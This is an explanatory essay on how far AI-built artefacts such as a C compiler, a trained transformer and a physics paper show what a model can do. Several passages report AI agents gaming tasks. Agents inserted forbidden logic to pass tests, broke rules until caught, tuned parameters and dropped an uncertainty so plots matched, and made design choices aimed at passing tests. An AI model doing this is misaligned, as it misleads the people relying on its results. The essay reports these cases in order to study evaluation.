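# AI-built work as evidence of what the AI can do

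## What an AI-built artefact can be evidence of

Developers, researchers and journalists often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) by its artefacts, meaning finished pieces of work that it made wholly or partly, such as computer programs, mathematical proofs, scientific papers and market reports. They infer that an AI that built something can build similar things. People judge one another the same way, from a portfolio or a driving test, and they are often right to. This inference is less secure for AI, because a finished program seldom shows how much help the AI had or how many attempts failed first.

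In January 2026, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor set hundreds of AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out one action after another) to write a web browser from scratch. They ran uninterrupted for a week and produced over a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary users, according to the essay version of *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). The agents ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, but this result alone may not show that GPT-5.2 can write a web browser.

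Observers disagreed sharply over how impressed to be by the project's million lines of code. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the lack of a statement of what the project was meant to measure. It was very impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but less so as an attempt to build software that someone would want to use.

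The model is the trained network alone, which takes in text and returns text. Lin needed a scaffold to get a browser from the model. A scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and passes it test results. The system is the model together with its scaffold, tools and computing budget, but not the people who start and steer it. Strictly speaking, a system wrote the browser, so "GPT-5.2 can write a browser" credits the model alone with what the whole system produced.

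Performance is what someone observed on a particular occasion. Capability is what a model or system can do under stated conditions. Elicitation is the effort people put into prompts, tools and budget to bring out the best a model can do. Writing in 2025 about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating capability as a single quantity, with each task either inside it or outside. He estimated that capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and on how people report the results. An Olympiad medal is meaningful because everyone knows that contestants work alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours a day, but people usually see an AI-built artefact without knowing the conditions under which it was made.

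### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is the behaviour that expresses that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. Many kinds of constraint can keep performance from reflecting competence. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies' clumsy hands likewise hide what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if it did not exist, yet when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects floated in mid-air, they stared for longer, apparently surprised.

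Removing a constraint can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was stronger evidence that he lacked the ability. Firestone asks for the same "species-fair" treatment of machines, in which researchers find out what is holding the machine back, remove it or allow for it, and then look at what difference remains.

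Firestone was mainly interested in machines that fail, but an artefact is a success, and successes can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to both cases. A student who cheats can pass without competence, and a student who panics can fail despite having it. Anyone who judges artefacts needs to consider both possibilities, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers on language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount good results and seldom to excuse bad ones.

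One correct output is not enough for a model to count as having a capability, since luck could produce it. Even many correct outputs are not enough if the model has memorised the answers. A better criterion can be adapted from the conditional analysis, a philosophical account of human ability that goes back at least to G. E. Moore. In its simplest form, a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. It is unclear what "trying" means for a model, so the adapted account requires only that the output is best explained as aimed at the task, and not at something else such as reciting a stored text. A model then has the capability if, under some background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling its output, a set of tools), its output reliably succeeds over a range of instances whenever it is aimed at the task.

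One can test the "aimed at" part by changing the request. If a model has written a correct program for sorting a list, a tester can ask for a peculiar order that no textbook uses. A model that works the program out should write different code, while one that recites will return the familiar code and get the wrong answer. The tester can also reword the original request without changing its meaning, and the new program should sort just as well. These tests take little work for short tasks, but for a browser each variation could take about as much work as the original project, so the rival explanations tend to remain unresolved until someone examines the code.

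On this account, the model need only succeed under *some* conditions, which strengthens the case for using artefacts as evidence. A capability that appears after a month of work on prompts and tools is still the model's, provided the prompts and tools have not done the task for it. The same account also distinguishes what the model can do from what a person can do with it. An artefact that an expert got from the model over many sessions may be poor evidence of the first, even if it is excellent evidence of the second.

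### Capability as a probability

Engineers tend to put the matter in numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability task by task. For a task *q*, let *P(q)* be the probability that one attempt by the model passes a correctness check. The model is capable of the task if

*P(q)* ≥ 0.125.

The threshold is one in eight, so that eight attempts yield one success on average. Wang and colleagues treat a task as out of reach if *P(q)* is below about 0.023. They get this figure from a statistical rule of thumb that if *n* attempts all fail, the true success rate is very probably below 3/*n*. They set *n* to 128. Tasks between the two thresholds fall in a grey zone, where the model succeeds occasionally.

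The required success rate is a matter of choice. One success in eight may be enough for a proof that a computer can check in seconds, but it would be useless for a system that files tax returns. The definition also assumes a check that gives a clear yes or no, and no such check exists for a browser. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a related definition that averages over many tasks and many wordings of the prompt. They count a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline and small changes in wording do not destroy it.

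Under a definition of this kind, a single success establishes little. If a system succeeds on its only attempt, the usual 95% confidence bound rules out only success rates below 5%, which is short of even Wang and colleagues' lenient threshold. Two successes in two attempts raise the bound to about 22%. If the number of attempts is unknown, one success shows only that the success rate is above zero.

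### Five claims that one artefact may have to carry

Someone who points to the browser could be making any of five claims: that the system did this once, that it does it reliably, that it does it without human help, that it does it at a given cost, or that it can do similar tasks. People conflate these claims in conversation, but they need different evidence.

Of the five claims, only the claim that the system did it once is unaffected by selection, meaning the practice of showing the successes and leaving out the rest. If the system built one browser that runs, the claim is true even if a hundred other attempts were abandoned. The artefact does have to work, and the system has to have produced it; if a person rewrote half the code, the work is no longer the system's alone. This modest claim is often all that an impressive demonstration establishes, but it can matter a great deal when nobody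 thought the thing was possible, because a single real instance shows that it is.

Measuring reliability requires knowing how many attempts were made, including those that failed or that nobody ever saw. Selecting only the successes removes that number. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a one-off success may show that something is feasible and still give little indication of what to expect from a typical attempt. They recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many tries, next to the best result. Selection also misleads in short contests, where systems may generate several answers and submit the strongest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likens this practice to students working separately and then handing in only the best solution.

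The claim that the system needs no people concerns autonomy, the degree to which it did the work without intervention. An intervention is any human input after a run has started. Selection distorts this claim in a less obvious way. Projects are more likely to be finished if someone stepped in at the right moment, and people tend to publish finished projects, so published artefacts over-represent the steered ones. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the task when left entirely alone. With human guidance, one of them succeeded, and its network carried out multi-step computations that had not appeared in its training. If only the guided round had been published, with no mention of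 the guidance, readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about autonomy from a real result.

A reported cost can mislead because of which expenses are counted as well as which runs are reported. Suppose that each run costs $1,000 and one in twenty succeeds. The successful run itself cost $1,000, but it takes $20,000 of runs on average to get one success. Both figures are accurate, and announcements usually give the smaller one. Neither includes the wages of the people who built the scaffold.

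The last claim, that the system can do other tasks of the kind, is the one most people care about, but a single artefact offers the least evidence for it. People select the task as well as the run, and they pick tasks that suit the tools, often ones for which good tests already exist. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude, Anthropic's model, to rebuild Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites, and advertised 94% coverage of the original for $1,100 in computing fees. Kapoor and colleagues report that later analysts found lasting security weaknesses and doubted that the result would carry over to other software, because it had relied so heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already built.

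This last error comes from a habit that works well with people. If a stranger gives clear directions to the station, it is sensible to ask her about bus fares too, because people who know one usually know the other. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how observers treat machines the same way. They see one performance and assume the machine can do everything that a person who performed like that could do. His example was software that could caption a photograph of people playing Frisbee but had no idea whether a Frisbee is edible. Current models answer that question easily, but their abilities are still uneven. A 2026 survey by Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were strong on long coding tasks but brittle at operating software through a screen, where the tasks they could manage were ten to a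 hundred times shorter. A person who can write a browser can certainly use one, but the same can't be assumed of an AI system. Brooks later added that in most successful deployments a human somewhere in the loop makes up for the system's weaknesses, which makes the overestimate harder to notice.

### Why failure is weak evidence of inability

If a team tries to build a browser with AI and fails, that is weaker evidence that the AI can't do it than a success would be that it can. A success requires every necessary part to have worked, whereas a single broken part can cause a failure and may have nothing to do with the capability in question. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that stall at a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), reach a service's usage limit, or get stuck on a badly made button. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026)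 makes the same point about single test questions, where a wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or from a grader that misread the reply. It therefore treats a wrong answer as an observation and makes a diagnosis only after failures accumulate under similar conditions.

The computing budget is a similar constraint. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that refines its answer internally before replying. They show it a sentence about glow sticks in jars that were not big enough, and it has to identify which of the two was too big. After a few internal steps it ranks the wrong answer higher, and after more steps the right one, though the network itself has not changed. Someone who had tested it only with the small budget would have concluded that it had a gap in common sense.

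Long projects make this worse, for an arithmetical reason that Wang and colleagues explain. If a task has five steps in a row and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Such a model has about a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, even though it can do every step. If its success rate per step rises to 70%, it completes the task about 17% of the time, which is above the one-in-eight threshold. A scaffold can have a similar effect without changing the model. If the system can test whether each step is right and try it up to eight times, the original 30% model completes the task about 74% of the time. A project may therefore fail because of the scaffold rather than the model.

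Evidence from failures also goes out of date. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent in charge of a small office shop. According to Kapoor and colleagues, poor planning, invented facts and reckless discounts cost it nearly all its revenue. A later phase used newer models and more locations, and Anthropic reported a profit every week. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal still talked the agent into giving the stock away. The first result was a fair account of one system in one month, but it did not hold as a general judgment of how well AI can run a shop.

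Failure can still be useful evidence. Nim's failure was informative because his teachers had already removed the obvious obstacle. An AI's repeated failure deserves similar weight when it has had a generous budget and sound tools and has been asked in several ways.

### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks that a computer grades automatically, avoid some of these weaknesses. The number of attempts is known, every model works under the same conditions, and no engineer steps in halfway. But benchmarks also have defects, which can lead them to overstate or understate what a model can do.

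Benchmarks overstate ability because a task that is precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Kapoor and colleagues observe that modern training runs increasingly look like benchmarks, that at least one leading testing platform is also a training platform, and that test questions leak into training data, either verbatim or paraphrased. A model can also learn behaviour that raises its score but would be harmful in practice. For example, always guessing improves a score on multiple-choice medical questions but would be dangerous in a clinic. Similarly, a software project's maintainers would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass its tests.

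Benchmarks understate ability for reasons closer to Firestone's. Hundreds of tasks have to share a budget, so each gets little. A C compiler that Claude agents wrote for Anthropic cost about $20,000, and the first test in CRUX, the programme that Kapoor and colleagues run, cost about $1,000; nobody will repeat either several hundred times. No one can stand by to solve CAPTCHAs across a large suite, so failures caused by such incidental obstacles are counted as inability. Benchmarks also report average performance under a tight budget, which is of little use to a government that wants to know whether AI could soon flood an app store with submissions. It needs to know the best a well-equipped system can do, because results that are expensive and rare now may be cheap and common within a year.

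This is the real argument for using artefacts as evidence, and it is a strong one. Kapoor and colleagues propose a method called open-world evaluation, in which an agent does one or a few long, realistic tasks and people study closely how it went. People may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, much as Nim's teachers replaced speech with signs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to reproduce and cannot rank models, since two runs of one agent may differ by more than two agents do. The help that lets an agent show the most it can do also makes it harder to tell what the agent did from what people did, so a headline can overstate the agent's autonomy unless someone has documented each intervention.

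### How far one artefact should move an estimate

Bayes' rule puts a number on all this. In its odds form it multiplies the odds that a reader gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

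Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain model can do a browser-sized project unaided. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

| What the reader sees | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A success in a documented, unselected run | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
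| A success with undisclosed steering and selection | 0.95 | 0.6 | about 1.6 | about 28% |
| A failure in a documented, unselected run | 0.4 | 0.95 | about 0.42 | about 10% |

In the documented case, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The browser in the next row may be identical, but it barely changes the reader's estimate, because the evidence, in Bayes' sense, is that the reader came to see a finished browser, and the probability of that depends on everything that happened on the way to publication. The failure divides the odds by about 2.4, whereas the documented success multiplied them by 12, so the failure is weaker evidence. Its effect would shrink further if obstacles such as CAPTCHAs made a capable model even more likely to fail.

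Steering and selection raise the probability of seeing the artefact from 0.6 to 0.95 if the claim is true, and from 0.05 to 0.6 if it is false. The second increase weakens the artefact as evidence, and anything that makes the artefact more likely even if the claim is false is a confound. An engineer who fixes each problem as it appears can get a browser out of a model that would never have finished alone. Selection can have the same effect without anyone touching the code. If a model that lacks the capability still succeeds by luck in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one success in 18 independent runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%, so leaving the other 17 runs out of the report is enough to produce the increase from 0.05 to 0.6.

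However spectacular the artefact, if its probability under a false claim stays at 0.6, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6. A sceptic who began at 20% therefore cannot end above about 29%, even if a capable model would have been certain to succeed. A reader who began at 50% would end at 92% after the documented run and 61% after the undisclosed one, so two people can look at the same unexplained browser and reasonably disagree about whether the claim is probably true. For the sceptic to reach 75% when the probability under a true claim is 0.95, the probability under a false claim would have to fall from 0.6 to about 0.08. Supporting that lower figure requires a record of what people did during the work and how many runs they made.

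## Working out what people contributed

People can shape an AI-built artefact heavily without writing any of it. To find out how much they did, it helps to go through everything they could have done, in roughly the order in which a project calls for it:

1. Choosing the task. One with a clear test of success and many published solutions is easier than most.
2. Specifying it. A specification may state only the goal, or it may also settle the hardest design decisions.
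3. Dividing it up. Whoever breaks a large problem into pieces that an agent can manage has done part of the planning.
4. Building the verifier, which is whatever tells good output from bad during the work: a test suite, a reference program, a proof checker, another model or a person.
5. Correcting course. This can mean restarting a crashed machine, or pointing out the one mistake on which everything else depends.
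6. Choosing among drafts. People may keep the best of several attempts, as OpenAI did for some of its submissions to First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics.
7. Editing the result, from fixing typing errors to rewriting the argument.

Much of what people contribute happens before a run starts, so it does not count as intervention. A team can spend weeks on the specification and the tests and still report, truthfully, that nobody intervened.

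### A C compiler, input by input

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. People wrote none of the code, but going through the checklist shows that Carlini did a good deal of other work.

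The person who had Claude build a C compiler chose a favourable task. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He thinks compilers suit current AI unusually well because engineers build them in clear layers with consistent names, and because it is easy to tell whether they work. He also thinks Claude's training data clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

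Carlini's specification was short. He asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch with no outside components, that would accept the same input as GCC, compile Linux and support several kinds of processor. He also made some design decisions, such as requiring the compiler to translate programs first into an intermediate form in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easier to run several rounds of optimisation. He gave no detail on how to do any of this.

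Carlini let the agents divide most of the work themselves. Each one picked its next job, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see. No person or supervising agent assigned these jobs, but Carlini gave some agents standing roles. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, one worked on the efficiency of the programs it produced, one criticised the design as an experienced programmer might, and one kept up the documentation.

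He put most of his effort into the verifier. He looked for high-quality test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source packages with the new compiler, watched for the mistakes Claude was making and designed new tests to catch them. He also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines, because long printouts take up too much of the limited text a model can consider at once. They also had a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases, because Claude cannot tell the time and would otherwise spend hours on testing.

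Carlini describes two major course corrections. Near the end of the project, agents began to break working features whenever they added new ones. He set up continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every change, and enforced it strictly enough to keep harmful changes out. The other came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then each agent could take a different failing test, but the kernel was a single giant task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

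Carlini used GCC to get the agents unstuck. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, narrowing the search. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. GCC contributed no code to the compiler, but Carlini, not the agents, had worked out why the whole team was stuck and found a new way to divide the job.

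People seem to have done little choosing among drafts, since Carlini describes a single body of code that grew for two weeks, with no rival versions. Nobody edited the result either. A person wrote one paragraph of the project's public repository, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, and Claude wrote the rest. According to that paragraph, a human guided some of the process by writing tests but never debugged alongside Claude or commented on the quality of its code. The paragraph is a fair account of who wrote what, but it omits the agents' roles, the prescribed intermediate form and the comparison with GCC. In *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, Edwards (2026) describes the agents as working with minimal supervision. This is incomplete in the same way, because Carlini hardly supervised the agents' code but closely supervised the environment they worked in.

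### Where the tests ran out

Carlini acknowledges several limits in the compiler. A standard PC starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Claude could not get the code for that mode under Linux's 32-kilobyte limit. The output came to over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a file that runs, were also buggy at first, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The repository now has built-in versions switched on by default. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none.

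Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, because new features and repairs kept breaking features that already worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. The remaining faults are better evidence of a real limit than they would have been if the model had worked without so much help.

Lattner called the compiler a milestone, mainly because Claude had kept a large system coherent across many parts. He compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement. He found nothing novel in it. Several design choices looked to him like attempts to pass the tests, where a person would have built something more general, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

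John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist, checked this directly. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, tools that generate random C programs to find miscompilations, where a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. Earlier testing with these tools had found 14 miscompilations in 101 programs from Csmith and 5 in 101 from YARPGen. Regehr cut failing programs down to a few lines each and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use them to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 programs from each tool produced no further miscompilations.

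Regehr's result softens Lattner's criticism. A compiler built only to satisfy its tests might have been beyond repair, but this one needed only a handful of fixes to look correct on the part of C that the tools cover. Still, the bugs were elementary ones that Regehr would not expect in any serious compiler, and Claude fixed them only after he supplied new tests. In a later essay, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), he reported 34 easily found miscompilation bugs and argued that Claude would have avoided them if Carlini had tested with Csmith and YARPGen. He also offered, as a guess, that Claude would have produced much faster programs if the tests had counted the instructions they executed.

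The same explanation fits another gap, which is that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that declare two variables with the same name in the same place. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) traces this to training data, which consists mostly of code without such errors. The tests may also be a cause. Each of the repository's end-to-end tests pairs a C program with the output it should print, so these tests don't check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. Whichever cause matters more, the compiler is good at what Carlini measured and much weaker elsewhere, so its quality reflects his choice of tests as well as Claude's ability.

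### The same project on successive models

Carlini had given the compiler project to every generation of Claude 4. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could compile Linux.

This sequence is stronger evidence about the model than the finished compiler is. The compiler alone doesn't show how much of the result came from the tests, the specification and Carlini's experience. Opus 4.5 also had a skilled supervisor and a well-chosen task, so those advantages cannot explain why Opus 4.6 did better.

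Several things besides the model may have changed between attempts. Carlini wrote new tests in response to failures, so later models probably had better ones. He presents teams of parallel agents as a new approach, which suggests that earlier models may have worked as single agents, and he does not report the budget for their attempts. He also had more practice each time. The comparison with GCC matters most because it removed the obstacle that kept the agents from compiling Linux, and Carlini does not say whether Opus 4.5 ever had it. Luck could also explain part of the difference if each model had only one or two attempts.

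Running Opus 4.5 again with the final tests, the same number of agents and the same budget would settle most of this, and would cost perhaps another $20,000. But the comparison would show only whether one model is better than the other at this task when both have help, not how well Opus 4.6 would do without it.

### Guidance while the work is under way

Carlini helped the agents mostly through tests. In other projects, people talk to the agent as it works, which makes it harder to tell whose ideas are whose. The experiment in which agents tried to train a small neural network to act as a computer is a good example, because Dimitris Papailiopoulos described his own messages in *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026).

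Papailiopoulos wanted a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that could carry out a single instruction that subtracts one number from another, then jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. Any program can be written as a long enough series of these steps. He gave the same prompt to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex. The agents could train the network or set its internal numbers, known as weights, by hand, but they could not put ordinary program logic inside it. To succeed, the network had to reach at least 99% accuracy on each of four groups of tests.

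Both agents first tried to train a network and failed. Codex then took a shortcut, adding ordinary program logic to the network piece by piece until it passed the tests. Claude Code did something similar, but Papailiopoulos asked whether one of its components belonged in a real transformer. It admitted that the component did not, rebuilt the network properly and set the weights by hand. This version passed every test with four layers, while Papailiopoulos's own group had once needed nine. Kapoor and colleagues describe this round as fully autonomous, but the legitimate solution came after Papailiopoulos's question. It was also a hand-built computer, and he wanted a trained one.

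So he began to guide the agents. He sent Codex about 26 messages, most of them things a manager might say, such as to use the faster processor, try a bigger model or not give up. His 22 messages to Claude Code were more substantive. He twice caught it breaking the rules and corrected it. He also asked why it treated every possible number as a separate symbol, about 65,000 in all, when it could split numbers into bytes and use 256. He thinks this suggestion was arguably the main reason the training worked. Claude Code did all the engineering and contributed some useful ideas about the order of training. The resulting network ran programs it had never seen, including division and square roots, with over 99.5% accuracy.

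The two agents received similar numbers of messages, so counting interventions would not have shown how they differed. Papailiopoulos concludes that giving direction mattered more than urging an agent to try harder. That is plausible, but his experiment cannot establish it, because Codex was working with numbers up to about 8 million and Claude Code with numbers no higher than 128. He says that as a reviewer he would reject the comparison as confounded. The result for Claude Code alone is firmer, since it failed to train the network without his ideas and succeeded with them.

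Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, set himself stricter rules, which he describes in *Vibe physics* (2026). Over two weeks in December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research paper using only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on calculations by other AI models. The research paper concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student. He was confident he could solve it himself, and he could check every step.

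Schwartz first asked each of the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed badly. He then had three models draft a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude completed the stages in about two and a half hours of work, and a professional-looking 20-page draft was ready after three days. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty that it considered too large and then smoothed the curve. Getting the results right took about another week.

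The most serious error was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to be sure that this was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles, and Claude did so. Claude also did not know which standard checks to run on its results, although it could do each one in about five minutes once he named it.

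Schwartz reports 270 sessions, 110 drafts, 51,248 messages and 50 to 60 hours of his oversight. Typing all those messages in that time would have meant about one every four seconds, so he cannot have typed most of them. The hours are a better measure of his contribution, but they leave out the years of training that let him recognise a wrong formula. Claude did not do all the remaining work. By Schwartz's own account, OpenAI's GPT solved the hardest integral and Claude incorporated the answer, although the paper's acknowledgements credit Claude with every calculation.

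Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, and one to two years with a student. These are one person's estimates for one paper, but they suggest that Claude is very useful to an expert. As he claims, he also showed that some set of prompts can get Claude to do research at this level, which matters if capability means what a model can do under *some* conditions. But in one of those prompts, he told Claude that its central formula was wrong, and only someone who could spot that error would have written that prompt.

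### The Clever Hans objection

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin who appeared to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who unintentionally relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. Hans could not answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that when people know what a right answer looks like and keep prompting a model until it gives one, the model may only be guessing while they steer it. They then deserve the credit for the answer, and the method is of little use on problems whose answers they cannot check. Kambhampati was writing about GPT-4 and thought that language models did not reason at all. Later models have made that view hard to defend, but the objection to repeated prompting applies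 to a model of any strength.

Kambhampati suggests asking whether the feedback came from a person or a program, whether it added knowledge or only prompted the model to try again, and who certified the final answer.

| Project | Source of feedback | What certified the result | Knowledge added by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Automated tests, which Carlini kept revising | Test suites, and whether Linux started | Correct outputs and the location of faults |
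| Trained transformer | Papailiopoulos | Automated tests | A few ideas, one of them probably decisive |
| Physics paper | Schwartz, with GPT and Gemini as extra checkers | Schwartz | Which results were wrong, and which checks to run |

The objection applies least to the compiler, because the results of automated tests don't depend on what Carlini hopes for, and other people can run the tests. In the transformer experiment, the tests establish that the network works, so only the credit for it is in doubt. The objection applies most to the physics paper, because the person who steered the work also judged it. Even there, the analogy with Hans is imperfect, because the horse's questioners supplied the whole answer, whereas Schwartz told Claude where the mistake was and Claude still had to derive the correct function.

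Feedback can also help without adding any knowledge, by allowing more attempts. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It got 16% right at the first attempt. They then gave it more attempts, with feedback ranging from a bare "incorrect" to a full list of errors. The content of the feedback mattered less than the number of attempts, since a model with fifteen chances is much more likely to produce a correct answer at some point. Much of the apparent learning from criticism therefore came from lucky guesses that an outside checker recognised as correct. When GPT-4 had to judge its own answers, it accepted only 4 in 100 cases, and all four were wrong.

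### How much a choice can supply

Information theory puts a limit on how much a person can contribute by choosing among a model's drafts. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of *n* drafts supplies at most log₂(*n*) bits, because that many answers are enough to single out any draft, so a pick from 16 drafts supplies up to 4 bits. If the model then continues the chosen draft in 16 ways and the person picks again, repeating this until they have made ten picks, the picks supply up to 40 bits in total.

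Forty bits is very little text, about five typed characters, so nobody could dictate a compiler this way. But it is enough to single out one path among 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. If *b* is the number of bits that the picks can supply, then

P(success with picks) ≤ 2ᵇ × P(success without picks).

Each path through the drafts, taken by itself, is an ordinary run without help. The picker can succeed only if at least one path does, and the chance of that is at most the sum of all 2ᵇ paths' chances of success.

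Suppose a project has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without help, it finishes correctly about once in 1,000 runs. With 16 drafts at each step and a person who always recognises a good one, it finishes correctly more than 99.9% of the time. If the model instead gets each step right only once in 16 attempts, it finishes about once in a trillion runs without help, and about once in 80 when the same person chooses from 16 drafts at each step. Someone who saw only the finished work could not tell these two models apart. To judge how much the choosing mattered, we need the success rate without it, which people who publish impressive AI-built work seldom measure.

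The limit applies only to picks, since a typed message can carry far more information. Bits also don't measure how valuable a hint is. Papailiopoulos thinks his hint about how to represent numbers arguably mattered more than anything else, but if Claude Code had been weighing 16 representations, he could have pointed to the right one with 4 bits.

Automated tests supply information too, up to one bit for each pass or fail. The agents that wrote the compiler ran tests for two weeks, so they may have received far more information than any person could provide by choosing drafts. Most of it came from the people who wrote the test suites, and some came from GCC. The agents could work for long periods without Carlini because so much human knowledge about C was already in a form that a computer could apply.

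### The comparison with human engineers

A natural reply is that human engineers get the same kinds of help. They work from specifications and test suites, colleagues review their code, and people still credit a programmer with writing a compiler if she checked it against GCC. Schwartz similarly says of physics that he would have had to check every step of a student's first project too. It would be odd to require AI to work without the help that people get.

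The reply does hold for one of the five claims that an artefact may be used to support, namely that the system did the work once. Claude wrote the compiler in the ordinary sense that an engineer writes one. It also derived the corrected function in Schwartz's paper, much as a student might after a supervisor had found the mistake.

Comparing the system with a human engineer does not show that it needs no people. At most, the comparison supports the weaker claim that the system needs no more help than an engineer would, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sixteen engineers who kept overwriting one another's repairs would probably have stopped to talk. Schwartz says that no graduate student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. On the other hand, Claude ran checks in minutes that might each have taken a student two weeks. The AI needed help with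 different things than a person would, so it is hard to say which of them needed more.

The comparison with engineers further weakens the claim about cost, because a company that employs engineers also pays their managers. The $20,000 for the compiler covers Claude's computing fees but not Carlini's time or the work of the people who wrote the test suites. Nor does the comparison strengthen the claim about reliability, since being entitled to help does not make a second success more likely. On similar tasks, an engineer who moves to a field without good tests can usually write some, whereas Carlini supplied most of his agents' tests. His project is therefore better evidence about tasks that already come with a thorough test suite than about tasks that do not.

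## Separating the model from its scaffold, tools and computing budget

Even when nobody intervenes after a run starts, the scaffold contributes to the artefact. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides the scaffold's work into selecting what the model sees at each step, carrying out its actions, and ending the run. On this view, an agent is a model combined with a scaffold, and a score belongs to the combination. Finding out what the model contributed requires running it with different scaffolds and comparing the results.

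### How a scaffold raises performance

The basic scaffold is a loop in which the model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing another. A model that writes a program in one go can't see whether the program crashes, but a model in a loop can run it, read the error message and try again.

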